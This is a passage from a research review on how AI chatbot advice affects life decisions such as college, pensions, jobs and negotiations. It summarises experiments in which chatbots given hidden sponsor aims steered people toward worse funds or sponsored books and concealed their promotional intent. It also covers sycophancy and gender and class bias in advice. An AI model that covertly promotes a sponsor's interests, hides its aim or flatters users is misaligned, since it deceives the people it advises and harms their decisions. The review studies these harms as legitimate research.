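| Switch to a better model | 0.8 points on four-year enrollment | 780 | How much models differ | 200 (a quarter of a counselor SD) to 1,600 (two SDs) |
| AI as a light advising program | 1.8 points on attending a college with a high graduation rate | 1,800 | How many users lose an equally good human advisor | 1,000 fewer (all) to 1,800 more (none) |
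| Agent that acts by default | 0.55 points on joining a pension plan | 550 | How many users let it act | 50 (1%) to 4,700 (95%) |

### Why the estimates may be too low

Advisors' time limited the human programs, but it doesn't limit AI. Among people who used AI for health, 65% told KFF that wanting a quick answer was a major reason. A student can ask a chatbot a question at midnight before a deadline, and ask again the next day without feeling that she is wasting anyone's time. If the effect of advice grows with the number of conversations, a program with a few scheduled calls is a poor guide to AI's influence. Remembering earlier conversations could also make a chatbot's advice more influential, but there is little evidence of this so far.

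People who choose to use AI probably follow its advice more than the average participant in an experiment does. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Experiments that recruit both groups will understate AI's influence on its users.

Most of the experiments used models that are now out of date. The pension study used models from early 2024, and the bank's system was even older. Newer models may give better advice and disagree with users more often. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as the previous version when people asked about relationships. Advice that opposes more bad plans should change more decisions, though users might also like the model less and stop asking it for advice.

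Finally, each estimate covers a single decision. Someone who asks AI about college at 17 may ask about a job at 22 and a mortgage at 30, and a small chance of being steered each time adds up over a lifetime. Reach is also rising, and doubling it would double every estimate if new users respond as current users do.

### Why the estimates may be too high

Reach counts anyone who used AI, including a student who asked one question about an application fee. In KFF's poll, 29% of adults had asked AI about their physical health, but only 16% had asked for help deciding whether to seek care. If the proportion is the same among students, a little over half of the 46% asked AI for help with a decision, and the estimate for AI as an advising program falls from 1.8 points to about 1.

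AI also lacks the authority of an institution. A counselor speaks for the school, knows which local colleges have admitted its students and can phone an admissions office. Students in Beirut couldn't register for courses until they had met their adviser. A chatbot can't require anything of a student, who can rephrase the question or try another chatbot until she gets an answer she prefers.

Students also choose when to ask. The New Hampshire coaches helped students who had barely started applying by midwinter. Such students are probably among the least likely to ask a chatbot how to apply. If those who do ask are mostly organized students who would have applied anyway, AI could reach nearly half of all students and still miss most of those whose decisions an advisor would have changed.

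## How far an AI advisor can push people toward someone else's goal

The estimates so far assume that nobody has told the chatbot to favor a particular college, fund or employer. That assumption may not hold for long, because AI models are expensive to run and advertising is an obvious way to pay for them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, report that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI products. Several recent experiments have measured how far a chatbot can move people toward a goal that someone else has chosen.

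### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is deliberately steering people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment, usually for someone else's benefit. A manipulator might misrepresent the facts or exploit a bias. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with rational persuasion, which openly offers facts and reasons that a person can examine and reject.

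Some nudges are manipulation, but not all. Automatic pension enrollment isn't manipulation if the employer explains it openly, but a default that a company hides to profit from it probably is. Honest but mistaken advice isn't manipulation either. If a chatbot recommends an overpriced fund because its training data made the fund look better than it was, the investor hasn't been manipulated, though she loses as much money as if she had been.

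Akbulut and colleagues separate the harm done by the way a person is influenced from the harm done by the resulting decision. Tricking someone wrongs them even if they end up making a good decision, and people can also be badly harmed by following sincere advice.

A chatbot that mentions only true facts is a harder case. Suppose a college pays to be recommended, and a student asks where to study nursing. The chatbot accurately tells her that the college has new laboratories, a high pass rate on the licensing exam and generous scholarships, but leaves out a nearby public college with the same pass rate and half the tuition. Because she asked for advice, she reasonably assumes that these facts were the ones most relevant to her. The company running the chatbot knows this assumption is false and profits from it. This selection of facts deceives her, and it counts as manipulation under the definition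 above. A researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) makes the same point about politics, where accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

If the chatbot told her plainly that the college had paid for the recommendation, and she understood what that meant, the recommendation would be closer to ordinary selling, as in a shop that stocks one brand.

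AI persuasion seems to work mainly by supplying facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one that was told to persuade. A chatbot told to persuade without evidence did much worse. The facts in that study supported the truth, but a sponsor could choose facts just as carefully to serve its own goal.

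### Two funds, one always worse

The cleanest test of AI advice with a hidden goal is Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Investors in this online experiment first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged a commission of 2 units on each purchase and took 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%. The value of an investment of *x* units per period was:

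final value = (*x* − commission) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

Both funds grow at the same rate, so which one is better depends on the amount invested, not on the market. For someone investing 100 units, the fund with the lower final fee is better, because ignoring growth it leaves 91.2 units (94 × 0.97) against 89.2 (98 × 0.91). For someone investing 45, the fund with the lower commission is better, at 39.1 against 37.8. The two funds are equal at about 67 units. So nobody can defend the worse choice as a matter of taste or tolerance for risk, as people usually can with a degree or a job.

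Some investors chose alone. Others could exchange up to ten messages with a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini. The researchers told the chatbot to promote a randomly chosen fund but gave it no persuasion tactics. A third group used the same chatbot but were told that it came from their bank, and that another participant representing the bank would earn a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. The rest got advice from human advisors, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting.

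| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot from an interested bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay advisors | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Paid professional financial advisors | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

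Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The chatbot with no stated interest raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Naming a bank with a stake in the choice as the source of the advice made no measurable difference.

The chatbot influenced people more than lay advisors did in both directions. Its lead over professionals is less certain, since only 200 investors got professional advice. When the chatbot and the professionals both promoted the worse fund, the difference in their influence was small enough to be due to chance.

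The chatbot could steer many investors away from a choice that most made correctly without advice. Among investors for whom the fund with the lower final fee was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the other fund. Many who chose it without advice may have been following a rule of thumb about low management fees, which a confident argument could easily override. Investors whom the chatbot had pushed toward the worse fund rated its advice 3.75 out of 5, nearly as high as the 4.08 the others gave it.

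These effects probably overstate what would happen with someone's real savings. Under the experiment's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, so investors had little reason to check the arithmetic. They also couldn't ask anyone else. But the task was hard enough that more than a third got it wrong on their own, and real pension fees are harder to work out.

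### Sponsored products and hidden aims

In a test closer to advertising, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, about what would be expected by chance. When a chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, 61.2% did. Most of the effect came from the instruction to promote the books rather than from the conversation itself.

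The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised nearly every sponsored book, but people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot warned about the others or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. This resembles the nursing example, in which the advisor doesn't mention the better college.

Only 22% of people whose chatbot openly promoted books reported any bias. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim lowered that figure to 15%. It also reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about a third, to 40.7%, which was still far higher than the share with a search listing.

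Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots created real conviction, because people who picked a promoted book were as willing to turn down $1 to keep it as people who had only seen a list of books. But about two-thirds of all participants took the dollar, which suggests that they didn't care much about the book they had picked. People may be easy to steer when they are nearly indifferent, in which case book choices would be a poor guide to major decisions such as marriage.

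Two other experiments covered more serious subjects, though still without serious consequences. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 233 people on imaginary problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases after talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim, compared with 28% after talking to a neutral one. (The abstract gives 36% for the neutral chatbot.) In emotional scenarios, such as handling a conflict, the figures were 42% and 13%. Harmful choices didn't increase when the chatbot was taught established psychological tactics.

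Akbulut and colleagues found something similar in a much larger study, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal concerning an investment, a health supplement or a public policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive. In the policy conversations, the first version used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, and the second in 8.8%. Yet the two versions often changed about as many minds. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the model's goal, though this is only a correlation.

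The effects were largest in finance and smallest in health, where the model sometimes did no better than cards with one-sided information. Success at promoting a fund is therefore weak evidence that a model can promote a medical treatment, and success at either is weak evidence that it can promote a college.

In both studies, giving the AI a hidden aim was usually enough to influence people. A company that banned a list of manipulative tactics would therefore leave most of the influence in place.

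### Covert and open persuasion

The most realistic experiment had a far smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SDs, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SDs, or 21 points.

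Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Part of the gap between the two effects may be because the policy rarely came up in ordinary use. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. If only 1 user in 20 discussed the policy at length, and those users moved by 20 points, the average shift across all users would be 1 point.

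Covert argument is probably also weaker when people do receive it. A chatbot that must not seem to be arguing can't lay out its whole case, and this seems to matter, since Salvi and colleagues' chatbot made fewer sales when it hid its aim. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but their own political leanings had no detectable effect in ordinary informational conversations.

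Neither the 1-point nor the 21-point figure applies directly to life decisions. The 1-point figure is probably too low, because someone who asks a chatbot which pension to choose has brought up the topic the sponsor cares about unprompted. They may also have no opinion about pensions yet, whereas most people have had years to form their political views.

The 21 points are probably too high for a real decision, because changing an answer on a survey has no consequences. The effect of a conversation also fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of it remained a month later. At that rate, 21 points would shrink to 8 or 9. Fading matters less for a pension form that someone signs the same evening than for a degree.

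Persuasion sometimes changes what people do as well as what they think. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. Donating takes only a minute, though, so this is better evidence about quick decisions, such as filling in a pension form, than about long commitments, such as taking a degree.

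### Human advisors with something to sell

Many human advisors have sponsors too, so it would be unfair to compare a sponsored chatbot with an ideal human advisor. Greubel and colleagues summarize several studies of such conflicts of interest. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) found that insurance agents in India who earned commissions recommended unsuitable policies that were strictly worse than the alternatives. Egan (2019) found that brokers sold the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities when they gained from doing so. Both studies describe real-world versions of the two-fund experiment, with much more than 10 pence at stake.

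Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that advisors may invest their own money in the costly products they recommend. An advisor who does this isn't manipulating anyone, so punishing dishonesty or asking the advisor to be sincere wouldn't help these clients. A chatbot could make the same kind of mistake without any sponsor if its training text was full of praise for expensive funds.

How much harm a sponsored chatbot does depends on what it replaces. In the two-fund experiment, investors who got bad advice from a chatbot chose correctly about 29 percentage points less often than investors who got no advice, but only about 4 points less often than those who got equally bad advice from a paid professional. A family that switches to a sponsored chatbot could lose a lot if they used to read the fee table themselves or ask a careful uncle, but may lose very little if they used to rely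 on a salesman on commission.

A human salesman can see only a few clients a day. Some salesmen are too ashamed to sell what they know is bad, and a former colleague can tell a reporter about those who do. But a company can change a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, and the chatbot will follow the new ones in every conversation with its millions of users.

### When a small average effect is a serious risk

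Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot where to invest $50,000, and a sponsor's instruction moves 1 in 100 of them into a fund that charges an extra half a percentage point a year. Those 10,000 people each pay an extra $250 a year, or $2.5 million in total, until they switch. Because the instruction costs almost nothing to write, the sponsor can profit from an effect too small to make any single conversation look suspicious.

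An effect of this size is also hard to detect. Reliably detecting a 1-percentage-point shift in a choice that half of people make would take about 40,000 people in each group, many times more than in any experiment described here. The company could easily check its own records, but outsiders can't see a chatbot's instructions. Asking users wouldn't help much either, since most of the people steered toward sponsored books didn't notice.

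An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a sponsor's instruction has no effect on 95% of users and moves the other 5% by 20 points, the average effect is 1 point. In Sabour and colleagues' study, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices after talking to the chatbots, and there is weak evidence that unemployed people did too.

People also tell chatbots things that would show a sponsor where they are vulnerable. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, describes research suggesting that people are more willing to disclose embarrassing money problems to an AI than to a human advisor, because they expect no judgment. These disclosures could greatly improve the advice, but they could also show a lender who is desperate enough to accept a bad loan.

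A small effect is not always serious. If a sponsored chatbot nudged 1% of students from one nursing program to an equally good one, hardly anyone would be worse off. The danger is greatest when the sponsored option is clearly worse, the decision is hard to reverse and the person has nobody else to ask.

### Competition, reputation and second opinions

The usual reply is that users will leave a chatbot that cheats them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the related argument that, in politics, the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass mind control, but it is a weaker argument about sponsored advice, because companies have only begun to experiment with it and a successful case would look like an ordinary purchase.

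Competition protects users only if they can tell good advice from bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which an assistant with a helpful or unhelpful record argued for a wrong answer. When people had received feedback on its earlier advice, the helpful assistant convinced 67% of them and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant convinced 48%, and a bad record made no reliable difference. So reputation may limit bad advice about restaurants, but someone steered into an expensive pension may get no feedback for 30 years, and even then won't know what the other pension would have paid.

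A company's reputation can still suffer when its hidden promotion is exposed. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books. But most of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

A second opinion is the most promising protection, and AI has made one very easy to get. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model a neutral question about which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. An investor who pasted the fees into another chatbot with no sponsor would almost certainly have gotten the right answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that a later correction could reverse the effect of a chatbot that had talked people into a conspiracy theory. But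 people have to want a second opinion, and someone who feels well advised has little reason to look for one. The second chatbot could also have the same sponsor.

Developers can also train models to refuse. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But GPT-5.2 was one of the five models that promoted sponsored books, and Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences among the five. A safeguard against falsehoods doesn't stop a model from praising one product and saying little about the rest.

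### Disclosure and the current rules

Disclosure, the remedy lawmakers try first, has worked poorly in these experiments. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning. The difference could be due to chance, though the results don't rule out a drop of about 12 points. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, labeling policy messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*).

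These labels disclosed different things, but none included the information people most needed. For example, investors in the two-fund experiment learned that the bank had an interest, but not which fund it wanted them to buy, so they couldn't tell in which direction to discount the advice. A notice such as "we earn more if you choose this fund, and the other one costs you less" might work much better, but none of these experiments tested one.

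The law mostly requires the weaker kinds of disclosure. Greubel and colleagues explain that since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require them to say whose interests the system serves. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive AI, but only if it impairs people's decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might not cover an AI that manipulates people into buying a slightly overpriced fund, even if a million people bought it.

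Financial law is stricter. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm whose chatbot recommends a particular fund based on a client's circumstances must generally act in the client's best interests and check that the fund is suitable. The law also bars firms from rewarding staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to confirm that a similar limit applies to programming an AI system to favor a product. But a chatbot that recommends only a provider, as theirs did, may not count as giving investment advice.

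In the United States, the rules depend on the type of firm giving the advice. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first. Brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which they can't satisfy through disclosure alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending a more expensive product isn't in a customer's best interest if everything else is equal. Greubel and colleagues propose an automatic check based on this idea. It would block any recommendation of a product that is worse in every respect unless the firm documents why it suits that client.

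These financial rules don't cover a chatbot that recommends a college, an employer or a divorce lawyer. General consumer law against deceptive business practices would cover some cases, but someone would first have to discover the deception.

For most life decisions, that leaves companies' own advertising rules. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what the chatbot said. Judging by the book experiment, the last promise matters most, because listing sponsored books first had little effect, while letting the chatbot argue for them had a very large one. Users can't check whether a company keeps such a promise, so Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of the instructions companies give their chatbots.

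## Whether shared AI advice makes people's choices more alike

A chatbot can push a whole population toward the same options even if nobody has paid for the recommendation. Advice from people varies a lot, because one student has an aunt who recommends nursing and another has an uncle who thinks everyone should learn a trade. Students who ask AI mostly consult the same few models. If one of those models tends to suggest computer science to anyone who likes math, a great many students will get that suggestion.

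### Similar advice, similar choices and similar errors

Similar advice can still lead to different choices. If a chatbot told a million students to study what they enjoy, they would still choose hundreds of different degrees. Similar choices can also be good ones. If a million workers all moved their pensions into a cheap, diversified fund, most of them would probably be better off. Shared errors are more worrying. If a model overestimates what graduates in one field earn, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake, and they may then have to compete for the same jobs.

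Concentration of choices is how far a population's choices pile up on a few options. A common way to measure it is to square each option's share of the population and add up the squares. If students split evenly among ten colleges, each college has a share of 0.1 and the index is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. Now imagine that a fifth of the students, drawn evenly from all ten colleges, follow a chatbot's advice to choose college A. The other nine colleges shrink to 0.08 each, and college A ends up with 0.08 + 0.20, or 0.28:

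index = 9 × 0.08² + 0.28² = 0.0576 + 0.0784 = 0.136

Choices are now as concentrated as if students had split evenly among about 7.4 colleges (1 / 0.136) instead of ten.

Identical advice can also make people's choices less alike if it points them to an option that few of them were choosing, and the index then falls. If the chatbot then moved 5% of all students from college A to one of the smaller colleges, the index would fall to 0.121.

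### One model compared with 600 counselors

Human advisors have leanings too, but with enough advisors those leanings mostly cancel out. In Mulhern's original estimate, school counselors' effects on four-year college enrollment have an SD of 1.7 points. If the effects of 600 counselors are independent, their average has an SD of 1.7 / √600, or about 0.07 points. If every student instead followed one model that leaned by 1.7 points, enrollment would shift by 1.7 points, about 24 times as much.

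This comparison is slightly too favorable to counselors because Mulhern's figure leaves out any bias they share. If counselors all read the same college rankings, their biases won't cancel out either.

It is also too harsh on AI, because people use more than one model. If users split evenly among *n* models, and any two models' leanings have a correlation of *r*, then:

SD of the average leaning = 1.7 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

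With five independent models, this gives 0.76 points. If the correlation between the models is 0.5, it gives 1.3 points, and a thousand such models would only lower it to 1.2. Competition between AI companies therefore adds little variety if their models lean the same way.

A shared leaning in AI advice doesn't necessarily make choices much more concentrated. AI would shift choices by an estimated 1.8 points if it worked like a light advising program. If that whole shift went to one of ten equally popular colleges, the concentration index would rise from 0.1000 to only 0.1003. The increase would be much larger if the advice favored a college that was already popular. For one with 28% of students, the index would rise from 0.136 to 0.141.

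### What AI advice favors

AI tends to pick popular things when it has no information about the user. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) asked 348 people to choose films, books and podcasts from catalogs of 150 titles, then had AI agents choose the same number of titles for them. The titles chosen by an agent that knew nothing about the person were 2.2 SDs more popular than those people chose for themselves. But when people chose for themselves from a catalog that ChatGPT had sorted, their choices were about as unusual and varied as when the titles were in random order.

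AI models mostly give textbook financial advice. In the simulations mentioned earlier, from *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), more than 99% of people would own stocks if they followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. They would own them mostly through diversified funds and hold a smaller share in stocks as they aged past 45. Individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency would each make up only a few percent of their portfolios. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice. Following this advice would therefore make people's finances much more alike and move most people closer to what economic theory recommends.

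They would also share some mistakes. In the simulations, people who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings, and retirees spent their savings too slowly. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the models often used the rule of thumb that retirees should withdraw 3–4% a year. Many human advisors recommend the same rule, so switching to one wouldn't necessarily correct this error.

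AI models tend to recommend AI when people ask what to study. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models 100 questions about what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. Each answer was a ranked list of five options. AI or machine learning appeared in nearly every list of things to study, in 61% of the career lists and in 41% of the investment lists. It usually ranked first when it appeared.

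Nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists, and it may well be a good field to enter. The salary estimates are clearer evidence of bias. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. When Trabelsi and colleagues changed only the job title to an AI one, the predicted salary rose by about 10%, but the AI jobs actually paid only 2.7% more. All 11 models' estimates were more optimistic for AI jobs than for the others, so a student who checked one chatbot's estimate against another's would probably get the same error from both.

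Evidence on broader life choices suggests that AI mostly picks the option most people prefer. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, with instructions to answer as a person would.

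People often gave a different answer when shown the same pair again a few weeks later, so the researchers first estimated how much of the disagreement between people was noise. They concluded that in an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% prefer the other. GPT-5.4 matched the majority in about 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and in about 92% when it reasoned first. It therefore predicts an American's choice better than another American picked at random would. But if everyone let it decide, they would all get the same life in each pair, including the 20% who prefer the other one.

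GPT-5.4 also gave more weight to living longer than people did. When it reasoned before answering, it valued extra years of life, relative to income, at more than twice the human figure. Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions about their attitudes, but its answers did not get meaningfully closer to what people wanted. Basic facts about someone don't seem to be enough to reveal unusual priorities, though a real conversation might.

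*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found that three models consistently favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection in everyday dilemmas. If the same preference affects advice about taking a job abroad, it would nudge many people toward leaving rather than staying near an aging parent, though the effect could be too small for any one of them to notice.

### How personalization can sort people by class and gender

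As expected, personalized advice makes people's choices somewhat less alike. When Matz and colleagues gave the agent a summary of a person's ChatGPT history, it chose less popular titles than the person did. But the titles it chose for each person were more similar to one another than the person's own choices were. In a separate test with Facebook pages, both the personalized and non-personalized agents favored popular pages, but the personalized agent favored them less.

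For life decisions, the greater danger is that a model personalizes its advice using someone's gender or income instead of what they want. This can happen without changing the overall concentration index. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and each group is spread evenly over nursing, teaching, engineering and finance, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Suppose a chatbot then steers all the women into nursing and teaching and all the men into engineering and finance, half to each field. Each field still has a quarter of the people, so the overall index is still 0.25, but the index within each gender has doubled to 0.5.

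Advice on job negotiations shows this pattern. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent four AI models 80,000 requests about job candidates who differed only in their first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models also ranked 25 terms to negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men, although the requests didn't mention children or personal priorities. Born and colleagues asked 500 Americans which of the 25 terms they associated with breadwinners and which with caregivers, and the models' rankings followed these stereotypes closely (a correlation of 0.71).

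Many of the individual differences were modest, and nobody had to act on the advice, so the study doesn't show that women would negotiate for less. But a woman who got this advice would have trouble spotting the problem, because asking for flexible hours sounds like good advice and she wouldn't see what the same chatbot tells men.

Some of the sorting comes from users. Choukhmane and colleagues took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added a phrase such as "I am a man". They found that about a third of the gender difference in recommended stock holdings came from the model treating the same request differently depending on the stated gender, and the rest came from men and women writing different requests. A company could therefore remove all of its model's gender bias and still leave most of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in what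 men and women want, which good advice should respect.

ChatGPT's advice on major life choices also varies with the asker's class. Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026), in *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, asked ChatGPT about decisions such as marrying, having a child and getting an education, and varied the asker's income and background. ChatGPT tended to confirm what people from low-income groups already do, and to prompt people from high-income groups to reconsider. Even when it suggested the same choice to both groups, it gave them different reasons.

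This could bring the two groups' choices closer together, if high-income people reconsider and then choose what low-income people choose. It could also make high-income people's choices more varied. In either case, low-income people would hear fewer new ideas, although they often have the fewest other people to ask.

AI models can direct students from many countries to universities in the same few places. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models to suggest master's programs for 360 fictional students from 40 countries, limited to programs where each student had a good chance of admission. Between 52% and 80% of the suggestions were in the United States or the United Kingdom. With the basic request, the three models together named only one of the 46 Indian universities in a world ranking.

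The same models recommended less prestigious universities to students with a "low-class" financial background. One model's recommendations for these students had an average prestige score 41% lower than its recommendations for wealthy students, even though the basic request didn't include grades. Shailya and colleagues object that scholarships could make top universities affordable. The models also tended to steer men toward engineering, and women and transgender students toward social policy. All three were small open models, much weaker than the ones most people use now, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

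Removing gender stereotypes from AI advice doesn't guarantee variety. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) tested an AI model that wrote career essays about men and women. When the instructions were deliberately biased, 93.5% of the essays about women recommended stereotypically female occupations. With neutral instructions, the model no longer sorted people by gender, but it defaulted to stereotypically male occupations for everyone.

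Sycophancy could preserve differences between people. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, asked five models about quitting a job, leaving a partner, having children, moving and making a large investment. They then told the models what the user had decided and asked them to agree. Most of the models moved toward the user's position, whichever it was. If chatbots behave like this in ordinary use, someone who wants to quit and someone who wants to stay would both be told they are right. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that even chats with a sycophantic model brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

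Asking about people's savings, health and family is a better way to learn how they differ than guessing from their names. In Cahyono and Subramanian's study, about half of the responses from OpenAI's o4-mini contained at least six questions, while 42% of GPT-4o's contained none.

### Whether different models give the same advice

The best-known evidence that AI models resemble one another comes from creative writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

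Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and reanalyzed some of the original answers. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two clusters. About 80% of the new answers compared time to a river, but others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

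Schaeffer and colleagues make a more important criticism of how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. The original paper compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to look different. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still passed the threshold for high similarity. The original paper's same-question pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. But neither paper collected metaphors from people, who might also think of a river first.

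*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a test question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, about twice the baseline rate or more. More accurate models also had more similar errors. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but asking a second model may become a less reliable way to catch the mistakes that remain.

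A second opinion still has some value. In an experiment with 348 people, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that advice from a small panel of AIs led to more accurate decisions than advice from one, though larger panels brought no further improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, so people can also ask a single model for more variety. For example, a student could ask for five very different careers, including some she has probably never heard of, instead of the best one.

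### When too many people follow the same advice

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most of their theory is about employers or colleges that use the same software to judge applicants, but some of the reasoning applies to applicants who share an advisor.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In a simplified example, two firms consider the same brilliant but unusual candidate. Each firm's recruiter has a 50% chance of recognizing her talent, independently of the other, so there is a 75% chance that at least one will. If both firms switch to an algorithm that has a 60% chance of recognizing it, they get the same answer, so that chance falls to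 60%. Similarly, if a popular model overlooks a promising occupation, all of its users may miss it, whereas 600 counselors probably wouldn't all overlook it.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, reached a more favorable conclusion about markets where firms or colleges have limited places. They found that, all else equal, a shared algorithm raises applicants' overall welfare. One possible reason is that an applicant who impresses one college will impress them all, so she can pick her favorite. But an applicant rejected by one college will probably be rejected by the others too, which helps explain why they found that the effect on each applicant depends on how much colleges or firms value the applicant and how much risk the applicant can tolerate.

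*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models a hiring market in which participants receive advice and calculates the most that total welfare could fall. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. Some people could lose a lot even if overall welfare falls little, and real markets may not fit the model's assumptions.

The best field evidence comes from a Danish trial with about 92,000 unemployed people, reported in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023). All had to visit the public employment service's website at least once a week. One group saw how many jobs were available nearby in the occupations they had listed. A second saw suggestions for related occupations that unemployed people had often moved into, and a third saw both. The comparison group saw only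 general information about the website.

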